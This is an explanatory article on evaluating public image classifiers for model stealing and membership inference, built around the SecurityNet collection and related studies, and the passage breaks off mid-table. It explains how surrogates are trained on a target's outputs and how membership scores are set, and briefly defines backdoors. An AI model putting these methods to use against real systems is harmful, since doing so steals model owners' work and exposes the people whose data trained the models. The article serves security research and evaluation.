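# Testing publicly released machine-learning models for known attacks

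## Public models, the attacks on them, and how success is measured

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Training starts with a network of arithmetic operations that contains adjustable numbers, called weights. The training software feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this many thousands of times. A trained image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability for each category it was trained on. A language model takes text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

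People who train models often publish them for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs over the internet. Security researchers have found ways to use either kind of access to copy a model, learn what data it was trained on, and make it misbehave. Testing a released model for known attacks means running those attacks against it, under stated assumptions about what the attacker can see, and measuring how well they succeed.

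A model's weights are stored as numbers, with no training example in readable form, but they may still encode some examples. Memorization is the encoding of specific training examples in the weights, so that someone with the model could reconstruct them. It differs from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The overfitting level is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a classifier that gets 98% of its training pictures right and 90% of new ones has a level of 8 percentage points. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, a review of leakage from trained models, note that memorization can start before overfitting does, and that models which generalise well can still leak sensitive data.

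### What an outsider can see

A public model is a trained model whose weights outsiders can download. Public language models are usually called open-weight models, whether or not the developer also releases the training data. Anyone with the weights can run the model as often as they like, retrain it, read the values passed between its layers, and compute its gradients, which show how to change each weight so that the model fits a given example better.

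An API (application programming interface) gives outsiders much less access. They can only send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs. The operator decides what those outputs include and can set a query budget, which limits how many inputs a caller may send. An API for a classifier may return the posteriors, which are the probabilities for every class (such as cat 0.91, dog 0.07, fox 0.02), or only the most likely class, "cat".

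Language-model services vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, describes a setting that returns the log probability of each token in a reply, though support for such settings differs from model to model. *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived OpenAI guide, gives a maximum of five likely tokens at each position, so callers did not get the full list of possible tokens. Where the setting is missing, the caller sees only text. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted language models, notes that an attacker may also be able to observe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and the time the service takes to answer.

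Researchers classify attackers by what they know about the system, but not always consistently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reserve "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. By that definition, someone who downloads a public model without knowing its training data is a gray-box attacker. Jegorova and colleagues would call the same person a white-box attacker, because that person has the weights. Anyone reading a claim about white-box attacks therefore needs to check whether the attacker also had the training data.

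For some attacks, access to the weights adds surprisingly little. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) states that black-box attacks on training-data privacy perform nearly as well as white-box ones, because the strongest single clue is the model's loss on an example. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so anyone who sees the posteriors and knows the correct class can compute it. Even when the posteriors are hidden, Jegorova and colleagues describe attacks that need only labels, in which the attacker alters an input and observes how easily the label changes.

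### The attacks and the people they harm

Model stealing harms the model's owner. The attacker sends inputs to the target model (the model under attack), records the outputs, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. Other methods recover some of the target's parameters directly. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) points out that training a good model takes data and computing power that are hard to obtain, so copying one amounts to theft of intellectual property. The attacker can also inspect the copy's internals to prepare further attacks. A public model's parameters are already available, so researchers who run stealing attacks on one use only its outputs and treat it as a stand-in for models behind APIs.

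Two other attacks harm the people whose data or writing went into training. Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues give the case of a model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease to predict drug doses. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Data extraction makes the model output pieces of its training data, which may include private details or an author's text. For language models, researchers can express the risk as an extraction probability, the chance that a model given the start of a training passage continues it exactly. Membership inference can also help with data extraction by picking out real training data from generated candidates.

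Backdoors and adversarial inputs mainly harm the model's users. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The model performs normally on other inputs, so a user who downloads it and checks its accuracy sees nothing wrong. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. This attack requires no tampering with the model. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision models misclassified as speed-limit signs.

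### Measuring a copy

Researchers judge a surrogate by its accuracy on the original task and by its agreement with the target, which is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. Suppose the target labels ten test pictures and gets eight right. The surrogate gets seven of those eight right and makes the same mistakes as the target on the other two, so it has 70% accuracy and 90% agreement. An attacker who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy, but agreement is more useful to one who wants to rehearse other attacks on the surrogate, because they need it to reproduce the target's errors too.

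### Measuring membership inference

Membership inference is harder to grade. The attack gives every example a score, and the attacker declares everything above some threshold a member. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75.

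The alternative is to limit the attacker's false-positive rate and count the members they find. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1% lets the attacker mislabel ten non-members as members. If the threshold that produces those ten errors also correctly identifies 150 members, the true-positive rate is 15%.

The two measures can give very different pictures of the same attack. Here are two invented attacks, each of which scores five members and five non-members:

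| Score | Sharp attack | Blunt attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | member | non-member |
| 0.97 | member | member |
| 0.62 | non-member | member |
| 0.60 | non-member | member |
| 0.58 | member | non-member |
| 0.55 | non-member | member |
| 0.51 | member | non-member |
| 0.48 | non-member | non-member |
| 0.45 | non-member | non-member |
| 0.40 | member | member |

In both columns members win 15 of the 25 pairings, so both attacks have an unimpressive AUC of 0.60. But the sharp attack scores two members far above everyone else. With a threshold at 0.9, it finds 40% of the members with no false positives. At the same threshold, the blunt attack flags one member and one non-member, which is no better than chance. Ten examples are too few to prove that the gap is real, and a researcher needs at least a thousand non-members to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. If the pattern held at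 that scale, though, those two people would have lost their privacy despite the attack's low AUC.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that a real attack can beat chance on average yet fail to identify members reliably. They trained a classifier to 92% test accuracy on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and tried a simple attack that labels any example with a low loss as a member. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, and it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its accuracy came from recognizing non-members, which made up all of the 1% of examples with the highest losses. The paper argued that researchers should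 report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and the field has largely done so.

That measure still averages over people, so a low value can hide a high risk to one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 examples, the leak raises the true-positive rate above the false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, and adding more harmless examples makes the system look even safer. Ordinary models show a milder version of the problem. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of Aerni and colleagues in which the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives was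 4% across the population but reached 99.9% for an individual example.

Evaluations can also overstate an attack's success. To learn how membership changes a model's outputs, researchers train reference models, some with the example in question and some without it, commonly on random halves of one fixed dataset. Because those halves overlap, the reference models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would, which makes members and non-members look easier to tell apart than they are. Jälkö and colleagues calculate that with halves, the estimated variance may be about half what it should be. By their simplest formula, which attributes all the variation to the choice of data, an attack with a true AUC of 0.60 would then appear to have an AUC of about 0.64. They also found that a single threshold for all examples produces different false-positive rates for different examples,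 so a reported rate of 0.1% is an average.

### Why researchers attacked their own models

To measure how well membership inference works, a researcher has to know for certain which examples were in the training data. The surest way to know is to train the target oneself, which also lets the researcher hold back data from the same source to serve as non-members and to train reference models. Comparing many targets means paying to train each one, so research groups tend to use small networks and small images. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked at some of the well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing and found that in all of them the researchers had trained their targets from scratch.

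Liu and colleagues built the testing software ML-Doctor in one of the more thorough studies of this kind. They ran four attacks: model stealing, membership inference, attribute inference (predicting a trait the model was not meant to reveal, such as race from a model that estimates age) and model inversion (reconstructing typical or plausible training pictures). They trained five network architectures on each of four image datasets, for a total of twenty target models. They shrank all the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and split each dataset into four equal parts, two for training and testing the target and two for the attacker.

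Models that were more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal. Against one architecture, ResNet18, membership inference was 68.4% more accurate when the training data came from STL10, a varied set of animals and vehicles, than when it came from Fashion-MNIST, a simple set of grey clothing pictures. Stealing worked better on Fashion-MNIST, with an agreement of 0.927 compared with 0.524 on STL10. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between success at the two attacks was −0.821. Liu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. An overfitted model is noticeably more confident on its training examples, which helps an attacker identify them, but an attacker who lacks those examples has trouble reproducing what the model learned from them. The datasets differed in more than overfitting, so the correlation alone could not settle the cause. Stronger evidence is that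 when they increased training on the same data from 10 passes to 100, membership inference improved and stealing got worse.

The explanation is plausible, but the targets were unusual in that all twenty reached 100% accuracy on their training data, while their test accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 91.6%. The resulting overfitting levels, from about 8 to 48 percentage points, favour membership inference. Somebody who publishes a classifier for others to use has good reason to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and may have far more data and computing power to do it with. Zhang and colleagues collected hundreds of public image classifiers to find out whether the results hold for models that other people trained and released.

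## Collecting and annotating hundreds of public models

Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security called their collection SecurityNet. They released a preprint in 2023 and presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024. They collected only image classifiers because security researchers had already studied these extensively. Companies also use some public models in their products. Amazon, for example, had built some models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, into its machine-learning service SageMaker.

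### Finding the models

The team collected datasets from two websites before looking for models. Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code, data and results, and covered most of the datasets that researchers commonly use. Kaggle hosts data-science competitions, often with companies and research institutes, and its datasets are more varied.

The researchers then searched for public models trained on each dataset. Their most valuable sources were model libraries such as torchvision, the official collection for PyTorch, a widely used package for building and training networks. Libraries usually hold well-known architectures trained on standard datasets. To get more variety, the team added models from Kaggle competitions and Papers with Code, though it could not vouch for their quality in the same way.

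The team next collected models released with research papers from the previous four years of ten leading conferences: four on security (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS), three on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and three on computer vision (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV). The researchers checked every paper from the security conferences by hand. For the others, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "CVPR 2022". They believe this search found most of the published models, though it could miss any whose page did not name the conference.

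The team discarded files that would not load, models with extremely low accuracy, and extra copies of models that appeared on several platforms. It gave no figure for "extremely low", so another group repeating the search might use a different cutoff.

### What the collection contains

SecurityNet holds 910 models. Zhang and colleagues label 245 of them security models because they came with a paper on machine-learning security or privacy. They call the other 665 benchmark models. Developers built most of the benchmark models to be as accurate as possible, but this group also includes the Kaggle entries of uncertain quality. The team left out the backdoored models from papers on backdoors because it wanted to run backdoor detectors on models it believed to be clean.

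The models cover 42 datasets in 13 subject categories, including medical scans, traffic signs and satellite images. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on a narrower range because benchmark models are concentrated on a few datasets. ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) is the most common, followed by CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits. For model stealing, the team mainly used 389 benchmark models (43% of the collection) trained on those four datasets and on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs.

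The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 910 models use 220 architectures, which belong to only 60 model types. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, for instance, are two architectures of the ResNet type that differ mainly in depth. Zhang and colleagues published a sample table of 100 benchmark models, 44 trained on CIFAR-10 and 56 on CIFAR-100. Eight of the CIFAR-100 classifiers are ResNets, with between 21 and 1,203 convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns). Models this similar tend to respond to an attack in similar ways, so testing eight of them provides less evidence than testing eight unrelated models.

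### Recording facts about each model

To compare attacks across so many models, the researchers needed the same facts about each one. Five of them went through the models and independently proposed categories. They discussed the differences, settled disagreements by majority vote and agreed on a codebook, a list of categories with a description of each. Then they went through the whole database again using the codebook.

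The codebook covers the task, the training data and the paper that introduced the model. For the data, the researchers recorded the subject, the number and size of the training pictures, and the number of classes. For the paper, they recorded the venue, the year, the number of authors, and the authors' institutions and countries. They also noted properties of the network, such as its number of parameters and whether it uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. A typical entry in the sample table describes a ResNet-20 classifier for CIFAR-100. It has 278,324 parameters, 21 convolutional layers and no dropout, and comes from a 2016 CVPR paper by four authors from the United States.

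Some categories require judgement. Zhang and colleagues labelled ImageNet-1k coarse-grained, because its classes range from animals to cars and park benches, and CUB-200-2011 fine-grained, because all its classes are birds. The distinction matters because two species of sparrow are harder to tell apart than a sparrow and a bench, even though ImageNet-1k has more classes.

The team reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 for its coding. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

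kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 models into natural scenes and medical scans, each putting 80 under natural scenes, and they agree on 90. They would agree on about 68 by chance alone (64 natural scenes and 4 medical scans). They reached 22 of the 32 possible agreements beyond that, so kappa is 22/32, or 0.69. To reach 0.915, they would have to agree on about 97 models.

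A Cohen's kappa of 0.915 is high, but it is weak evidence that the entries are right, because two coders who copy the same wrong number from a paper agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa also applies to two coders, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated a single value for five. This hardly matters for most of the codebook, since facts such as the number of classes leave little room for disagreement.

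For benchmark models, SecurityNet records the year in which the model type was first introduced, which ranges from 2012 to 2022. If a developer trained a 2016 architecture in 2021 with better methods, the database would still list the model under 2016. The country and number of authors likewise describe the paper that introduced the architecture, and someone else may have trained and uploaded the weights. A trend over the years in SecurityNet is therefore a trend in architectures and may not reflect changes in how people train them.

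### The accuracy gap

Zhang and colleagues wanted public models because they suspected that attack researchers had been testing weak ones. The target models in the well-known attack papers they reviewed averaged 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.5% for SecurityNet's benchmark models. More recent papers also used less accurate targets. One used a CIFAR-10 model with 79% accuracy, and another used models with 77% on CIFAR-10 and only 20% on CIFAR-100.

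The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the sample table have accuracies between 93.4% and 97.6%. Even the weakest CIFAR-100 classifier in the table reaches 69.7%, slightly above the average target in the attack papers, with only about 278,000 parameters. Attack researchers could therefore have used more accurate targets without training enormous networks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of tuning. A developer who wants the best possible classifier tries many training settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, while a security researcher often picks one combination and moves on to the attack. Tuning is probably part of the explanation, but membership inference researchers also hold back much of their data to serve as non-members, and a model trained on fewer pictures is usually less accurate however well its developer tunes it. Liu and colleagues gave each target only a quarter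 of the dataset. Less data does not explain every weak target, though, since Carlini and colleagues reached 92% on CIFAR-10 with half of the training pictures. The two CIFAR-100 averages also mix different architectures, so the gap of 9.5 points does not measure the effect of tuning alone.

To compare SecurityNet's own security models more fairly, Zhang and colleagues used only benchmark models with similar architectures. The security models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 formed two distinct clusters, both less accurate than the benchmark models. The security models overfit about as much as the benchmark models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, and generally less on CIFAR-100.

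However, these security models are a poor substitute for the targets in attack papers. Most come from research on adversarial inputs, where many researchers train a model on altered pictures to make it resist them. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so lower accuracy may reflect the developer's goal rather than a lack of care. When an attack works differently on security models and benchmark models, the cause could be either poor training or training for a different purpose.

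The team had little choice but to collect other public models, because it could not find a single published target model from research on model stealing or membership inference. Without the original targets, anyone comparing a new attack with an old one has to train new targets, which may account for some of the difference in success.

### What the researchers had to assume

Public models solve the problem of weak targets, but researchers can't set aside part of the dataset for the attacker. Liu and colleagues could do so because they trained their own targets. The developer of a public model has already chosen its training data, and retraining it on a different selection would produce a different model.

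Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker more knowledge. In their membership inference experiments, the attacker has a small part of the target's training set, and the non-members come from the dataset's official test set. In their main model-stealing experiments, the attacker sends half of the target's training images as queries. They describe the membership setting as a worst case, but this is true only of the attacker's knowledge of the data, because they did not train the reference models that stronger attacks use. An outsider with no access to the training data would be in a much weaker position.

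The experiments also depend on each developer having trained only on the official training set. Zhang and colleagues did not verify this for each model. They relied on the reputation of sources such as torchvision and trusted that developers used no extra data, kept training and test pictures apart, and included no malicious data such as backdoor triggers. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the same quality for models from less established sources.

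Mistakes here would distort the results. If a developer had also trained on the test pictures, the researchers would wrongly count those pictures as non-members. An attack that correctly identified them as members would appear wrong, and the overfitting level would fall close to zero. If the developer had added pictures from elsewhere, the model might do better on the test set, and the researchers would credit the architecture for an improvement that came from the extra data. If a model had a hidden backdoor, the researchers would count a detector's correct warning as a false alarm.

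All 56 CIFAR-100 classifiers in the sample table score 13 to 23 percentage points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. That gap would have been hard to produce by training on both sets, so test pictures probably did not leak into training. This does not rule out extra training data or a backdoor, and it does not cover the hundreds of models outside the table.

### Which models the results describe

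SecurityNet is a convenience sample. The researchers had no list of all deployed classifiers to sample from at random, so they took the models they could find and run. They acknowledge that searching for papers at leading conferences and using only PyTorch models introduced bias, but they consider the results representative because the collection is so large.

A larger collection does not remove this kind of bias. Adding more PyTorch models from the same conferences makes the average for such models more precise, but it doesn't show how attacks perform on models built elsewhere. An average also depends on how many models of each kind the researchers found. Suppose an attack copies classifiers for an easy dataset with 80% accuracy and classifiers for a hard one with 40%. With equal numbers of each, the average is 60%. With twice as many easy ones, it rises to about 67%, even though no model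 has become less secure. Results for a single dataset are therefore more useful than an average over all 910 models.

The most important models missing from SecurityNet are classifiers that companies and hospitals train on their own pictures. Membership inference, which reveals whether a particular picture was in the training data, can do real harm with these classifiers but is harmless with CIFAR-10. Researchers can use SecurityNet to study how an attack behaves on well-trained networks, but not to estimate what proportion of deployed classifiers leak private data.

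Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference research usually needs control over training. They ask researchers only to add a few public models as case studies, to check that a method also works on larger networks. This is a sensible use of the collection, and it does not require the sample to represent every classifier in use.

### Updates and availability

Zhang and colleagues planned to update SecurityNet twice a year to track whether newer models became more or less vulnerable. There is no sign that they have done so. In January 2026, their project page still described 910 models and did not mention a later edition.

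The code and data were also slow to appear. In June 2025, the repository named in the paper still carried the notice "Code and database coming soon". It contained the 100-model sample table, with attack results for each model, but the folders for the attack code held only short placeholder files. A note beside the table mentions a download link for each model, yet the table has no column of links. Anyone relying on that copy would have had to find the weights by name and write the attack code themselves. The researchers may have released more elsewhere since then.

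Repeating the original search would also be difficult because Papers with Code, one of its two starting points, shut down in July 2025. Coursera notes that the site's data remain publicly available. CodeSOTA, which offers itself as a replacement, says in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* that Meta closed the service on 24 or 25 July and that visitors were then redirected to Hugging Face. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards, which he checks himself. He started with high-impact papers, so a new search there would probably find fewer of the obscure datasets that gave SecurityNet its variety. Hugging Face lists a mirror of the revived site.

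### Collections that control the training

Other researchers have built much larger collections by training every model themselves. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, released 50,360 image classifiers in 27 groups, which they call zoos. To study what a network's weights alone can reveal, such as its accuracy or how its developer trained it, they needed many networks that differed in known ways.

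They used eight image datasets and three architectures, and varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the random seed, which determines the starting weights. In some zoos they changed only the seed and trained 1,000 networks. In others they trained ten networks for each combination in a grid of settings. All the networks in a zoo used the same training, validation and test images. They saved each network at every stage of training and also made sparsified copies, with many of the weights removed, for a total of 3,844,360 saved states. According to *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a thesis that describes the same zoos, the training took around 30,000 CPU hours.

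| | Liu and colleagues' targets | SecurityNet | Model Zoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 | 910 | 50,360 |
| Datasets | 4 | 42 | 8 |
| Architectures | 5 | 220 | 3 |
| Who trained the models | Attack researchers | Many outside developers | The zoos' creators |
| How researchers know the training data | They chose it | They trust the source | They chose it |

Model Zoos can include so many networks because most of them are tiny. The smallest architecture has fewer than 3,000 parameters, while the smallest network in SecurityNet's sample table has about 176,000. On CIFAR-10, the tiny networks average 48.7% accuracy when only the seed varies and about 35% when the other settings vary too. Few people would publish such a classifier for others to use. Zhang and colleagues also note that the zoos do not necessarily reflect the models available online.

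Later zoos have had other goals. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists one with more than 1.4 million small networks. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) criticises existing collections as unstructured, or as having only a rudimentary idea of diversity. It offers networks chosen to cover qualitatively different training outcomes. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, a newer type of architecture, but does not aim for the best-performing vision models.

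Three of the zoos in Model Zoos could still help attack researchers. They use ResNet-18, a full-sized architecture with more than 11 million parameters, and each contains about 1,000 networks that differ only in their random seed. These networks average 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.2% on CIFAR-100. A researcher could run the same attack on all of them to measure how much its success depends on the seed. This effect is harder to isolate in SecurityNet, because its models differ in architecture, settings and developer.

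The ResNet-18 zoos would not be enough for the strongest membership inference tests. Those tests need some reference models that were trained on a given picture and others that were not, but all the networks within each zoo were trained on the same pictures. A researcher would still have to train the missing networks.

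## Copying an image classifier from its outputs

Zhang and colleagues ran the same model-stealing attack on hundreds of the classifiers in SecurityNet, using only the class probabilities that each target returned. In the main experiments, they trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on those probabilities for 30 epochs, whatever the target's architecture.

The usual loss for this kind of training is cross-entropy. For one picture it is

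loss = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the surrogate's. Suppose the target gives cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05, while the half-trained surrogate gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The loss is

−(0.70 ln 0.50 + 0.25 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.20) = 0.49 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.87

The loss would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the surrogate matched the target exactly. Training pushes the surrogate's raw score for each class up or down in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that class. Here the push is 0.20 upwards for cat, 0.05 downwards for dog and 0.15 downwards for fox.

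If the API returned only the label "cat", the attacker would have to treat the answer as cat 1, dog 0 and fox 0. The push would then be 0.50 upwards for cat, 0.30 downwards for dog and 0.20 downwards for fox. Dog would be pushed down more than fox, even though the target gave dog five times the probability of fox. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that compared class probabilities with labels got better copies from the probabilities.

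Zhang and colleagues let the attacker send the target model half of its training set, which was 25,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and about 640,000 for ImageNet-1k. Few real attackers would have so many. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, describes attackers as typically having little or no access to the target's training data.

A thief who had the pictures and their correct labels could train a classifier without the target's answers. The answers would still be useful, because they include the probabilities of the wrong classes and show where the target makes mistakes, which helps the thief test adversarial inputs in advance. If the pictures had no labels, the answers would also save the thief from labelling them. Training a second ResNet-18 on the same pictures with their true labels would show how much the answers add to a copy's accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues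 do not report this comparison.

### Results on 389 benchmark models

The attack worked well on easy datasets and badly on hard ones. The table gives the averages for each dataset, with a dash where Zhang and colleagues report no figure. The last two columns show how much accuracy the copies lost when the team changed one part of the attack.

| Target's dataset | Surrogate accuracy divided by target accuracy | Correlation between surrogate and target accuracy | Loss with unrelated pictures | Loss with a larger surrogate |
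|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.953 | −0.603 | 27.8% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.796 | −0.693 | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | −0.873 | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.496 | −0.844 | – | – |
| CUB-200-2011 | – | – | 21.4% | – |

On ImageNet-1k, the targets averaged 73.1% accuracy and the copies 36.3%. The copies did far better than random guessing among 1,000 classes, but were too inaccurate to replace the originals. Copies of the bird classifiers trained on CUB-200-2011 were even less accurate, although their targets were about as accurate as those for ImageNet-1k. One likely reason is that half of the CUB-200-2011 training set has only about 15 pictures per species, compared with about 640 per class in half of the ImageNet-1k training set.

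On each dataset for which the team reports a correlation, more accurate targets produced less accurate copies. Most ImageNet-1k targets with an accuracy above 75% produced copies with an accuracy of 40% or less. The team's most extreme example is RegNetY-320, a network with about 146 million parameters, whose copy reached only 25.6%. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where all the copies were between roughly 74% and 79% accurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the attack is likely to fail on high-performing models, and that success against simple architectures does not guarantee success against complex ones.

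They also tried the attack without any of the target's training pictures, instead sending a subset of ImageNet-1k to the classifiers for the other four datasets. The copies got worse in every case. SVHN copies worsened more than CIFAR-10 copies, probably because ImageNet photographs look more like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles than SVHN's house numbers. Even the bird classifiers were harder to copy this way, although the attacker now had 100,000 pictures, including many birds.

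The last experiment used WRN-50, a larger network, in place of ResNet-18, and the copies again got worse. Copies of CIFAR-100 models lost nearly half of their accuracy on average. The losses in the table must be relative, since these copies had less than 50% accuracy to begin with and could hardly have lost 47 percentage points.

Across all 389 models, the correlation between a copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target was 0.991, so the team mostly reported accuracy. This correlation is less informative than it looks because it pools five datasets. Copies of SVHN models score high on both measures and copies of bird classifiers score low on both, so the correlation would be strong even if the measures diverged within a dataset.

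### Weak targets reverse the trend

They did diverge among the CIFAR-10 security models. In the more accurate of the two clusters, more accurate targets again tended to give less accurate copies, with a correlation of −0.362. In the less accurate cluster, the correlation was +0.998, so a copy's accuracy rose almost linearly with its target's. Many of these copies agreed closely with their targets even when both were inaccurate.

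A limit on how accurate the surrogate could become would explain the rise. No copy of a CIFAR-10 benchmark model got much beyond 79% accuracy, so that may be about the best this ResNet-18 could do with 30 epochs and 25,000 pictures. Below that limit, a surrogate that agrees with its target almost everywhere will be about as accurate as the target, so copying a 75% target gives a more accurate surrogate than copying a 65% one. Once the target passes the limit, further improvements in the target can't improve the copy. This would explain why the rise ends, but not the slight fall that follows.

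A researcher who attacked only weak targets would therefore conclude that better models are easier to steal, and would also overestimate how well the attack works. A copy with 64% accuracy seems nearly perfect if the target has 65%, but the same training method might produce a copy with only 77% accuracy when the target has 95%.

Some published studies may have this problem. Zhang and colleagues infer the same positive relationship from the results of Liu and colleagues, whose less overfitted targets were easier to copy. All those targets had 100% training accuracy, so less overfitting meant higher test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to attack benchmark models or train their own targets to a high accuracy. However, poor training may not fully explain the reversal, since many developers of security models were trying to make them resist adversarial inputs.

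### How far the attack itself was to blame

The copies may have low accuracy because strong models are hard to steal, or because the attacker trained the surrogate badly. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed attack that used few resources, and on CIFAR-10 there is good evidence that the surrogate could have been much more accurate. Carlini and colleagues trained their 92%-accurate classifier on the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures, with their true labels. An attacker with labelled pictures would have done at least 13 percentage points better by ignoring the target and training a good classifier on those pictures.

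ResNet-18 is also large enough for the task, since the ResNet-18 networks that Schürholt and colleagues trained on the full dataset averaged 92.1%. Oliynyk and colleagues got about 85% from SimpleNet, a network with only about 5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 20,000 pictures, for which the target returned only labels.

Poor training may also explain why the larger surrogate did worse. Zhang and colleagues describe training settings for ResNet-18 but none for WRN-50, and a larger network may need different settings or more epochs. It also overfits more easily when it has few examples. Consistent with this, the losses were larger on CIFAR-100, where the attacker had about 250 pictures per class, than on CIFAR-10, where there were 2,500. When Oliynyk and colleagues copied SimpleNet with 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate was slightly more accurate than a larger ResNet-34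 (82.2% against 81.7%), but with 45,000 queries the ResNet-34 was more accurate (96.3% against 95.3%).

Earlier researchers had also copied bird classifiers much more successfully. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends pictures from some other source and trains on the posteriors. A refinement uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, to choose more useful pictures to send. They report a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as $30. (Fritz is also one of the researchers behind SecurityNet.)

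Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). On CUB-200-2011, their target had 77.2% accuracy and their copy 70.9%, compared with 76.5% and 68.0% for Orekondy and colleagues. Both copies kept about nine-tenths of their target's accuracy without using any pictures from its training set.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. In both earlier studies, the target and the surrogate started from networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The surrogate could already recognize feathers, beaks and backgrounds, so it only had to learn how the target sorts birds. Pre-trained networks are free to download, so a real thief would probably use one.

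Atli and colleagues also found that this attack worked less well against a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch. The target had 84.5% accuracy and the copy only 61.4%, whereas a pre-trained target with 94.6% accuracy had given a copy with 88.2%. Hiding the posteriors reduced the copy's accuracy most when there were many classes. The copy of the bird classifier had 54.8% accuracy when trained with posteriors and 18.0% with labels alone. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the copy's accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%.

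Improved copying is harder to test on ImageNet-1k classifiers. A surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet-1k would already be trained on the target's task before the attack began, so its accuracy would be little evidence of stealing. These other studies therefore have no result comparable to Zhang and colleagues' for RegNetY-320. It is unclear whether a better-trained surrogate would copy that model well.

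### Which advantages help a thief most

Oliynyk and colleagues set out to explain why studies of model stealing disagree. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets: SimpleNet (91.8% accuracy), a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.6%), and a pre-trained ResNet-34 (97.1%). These are as accurate as many of SecurityNet's benchmark models. The attacker saw only the labels that the targets predicted.

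They trained 180 surrogates against each target, varying the surrogate's architecture, the source of the pictures, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and the method of choosing which pictures to send. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a harder collection of similar pictures) or from an image generator. The next table shows the agreement between a pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogate and each target after 45,000 queries.

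| Pictures sent | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from scratch | Pre-trained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
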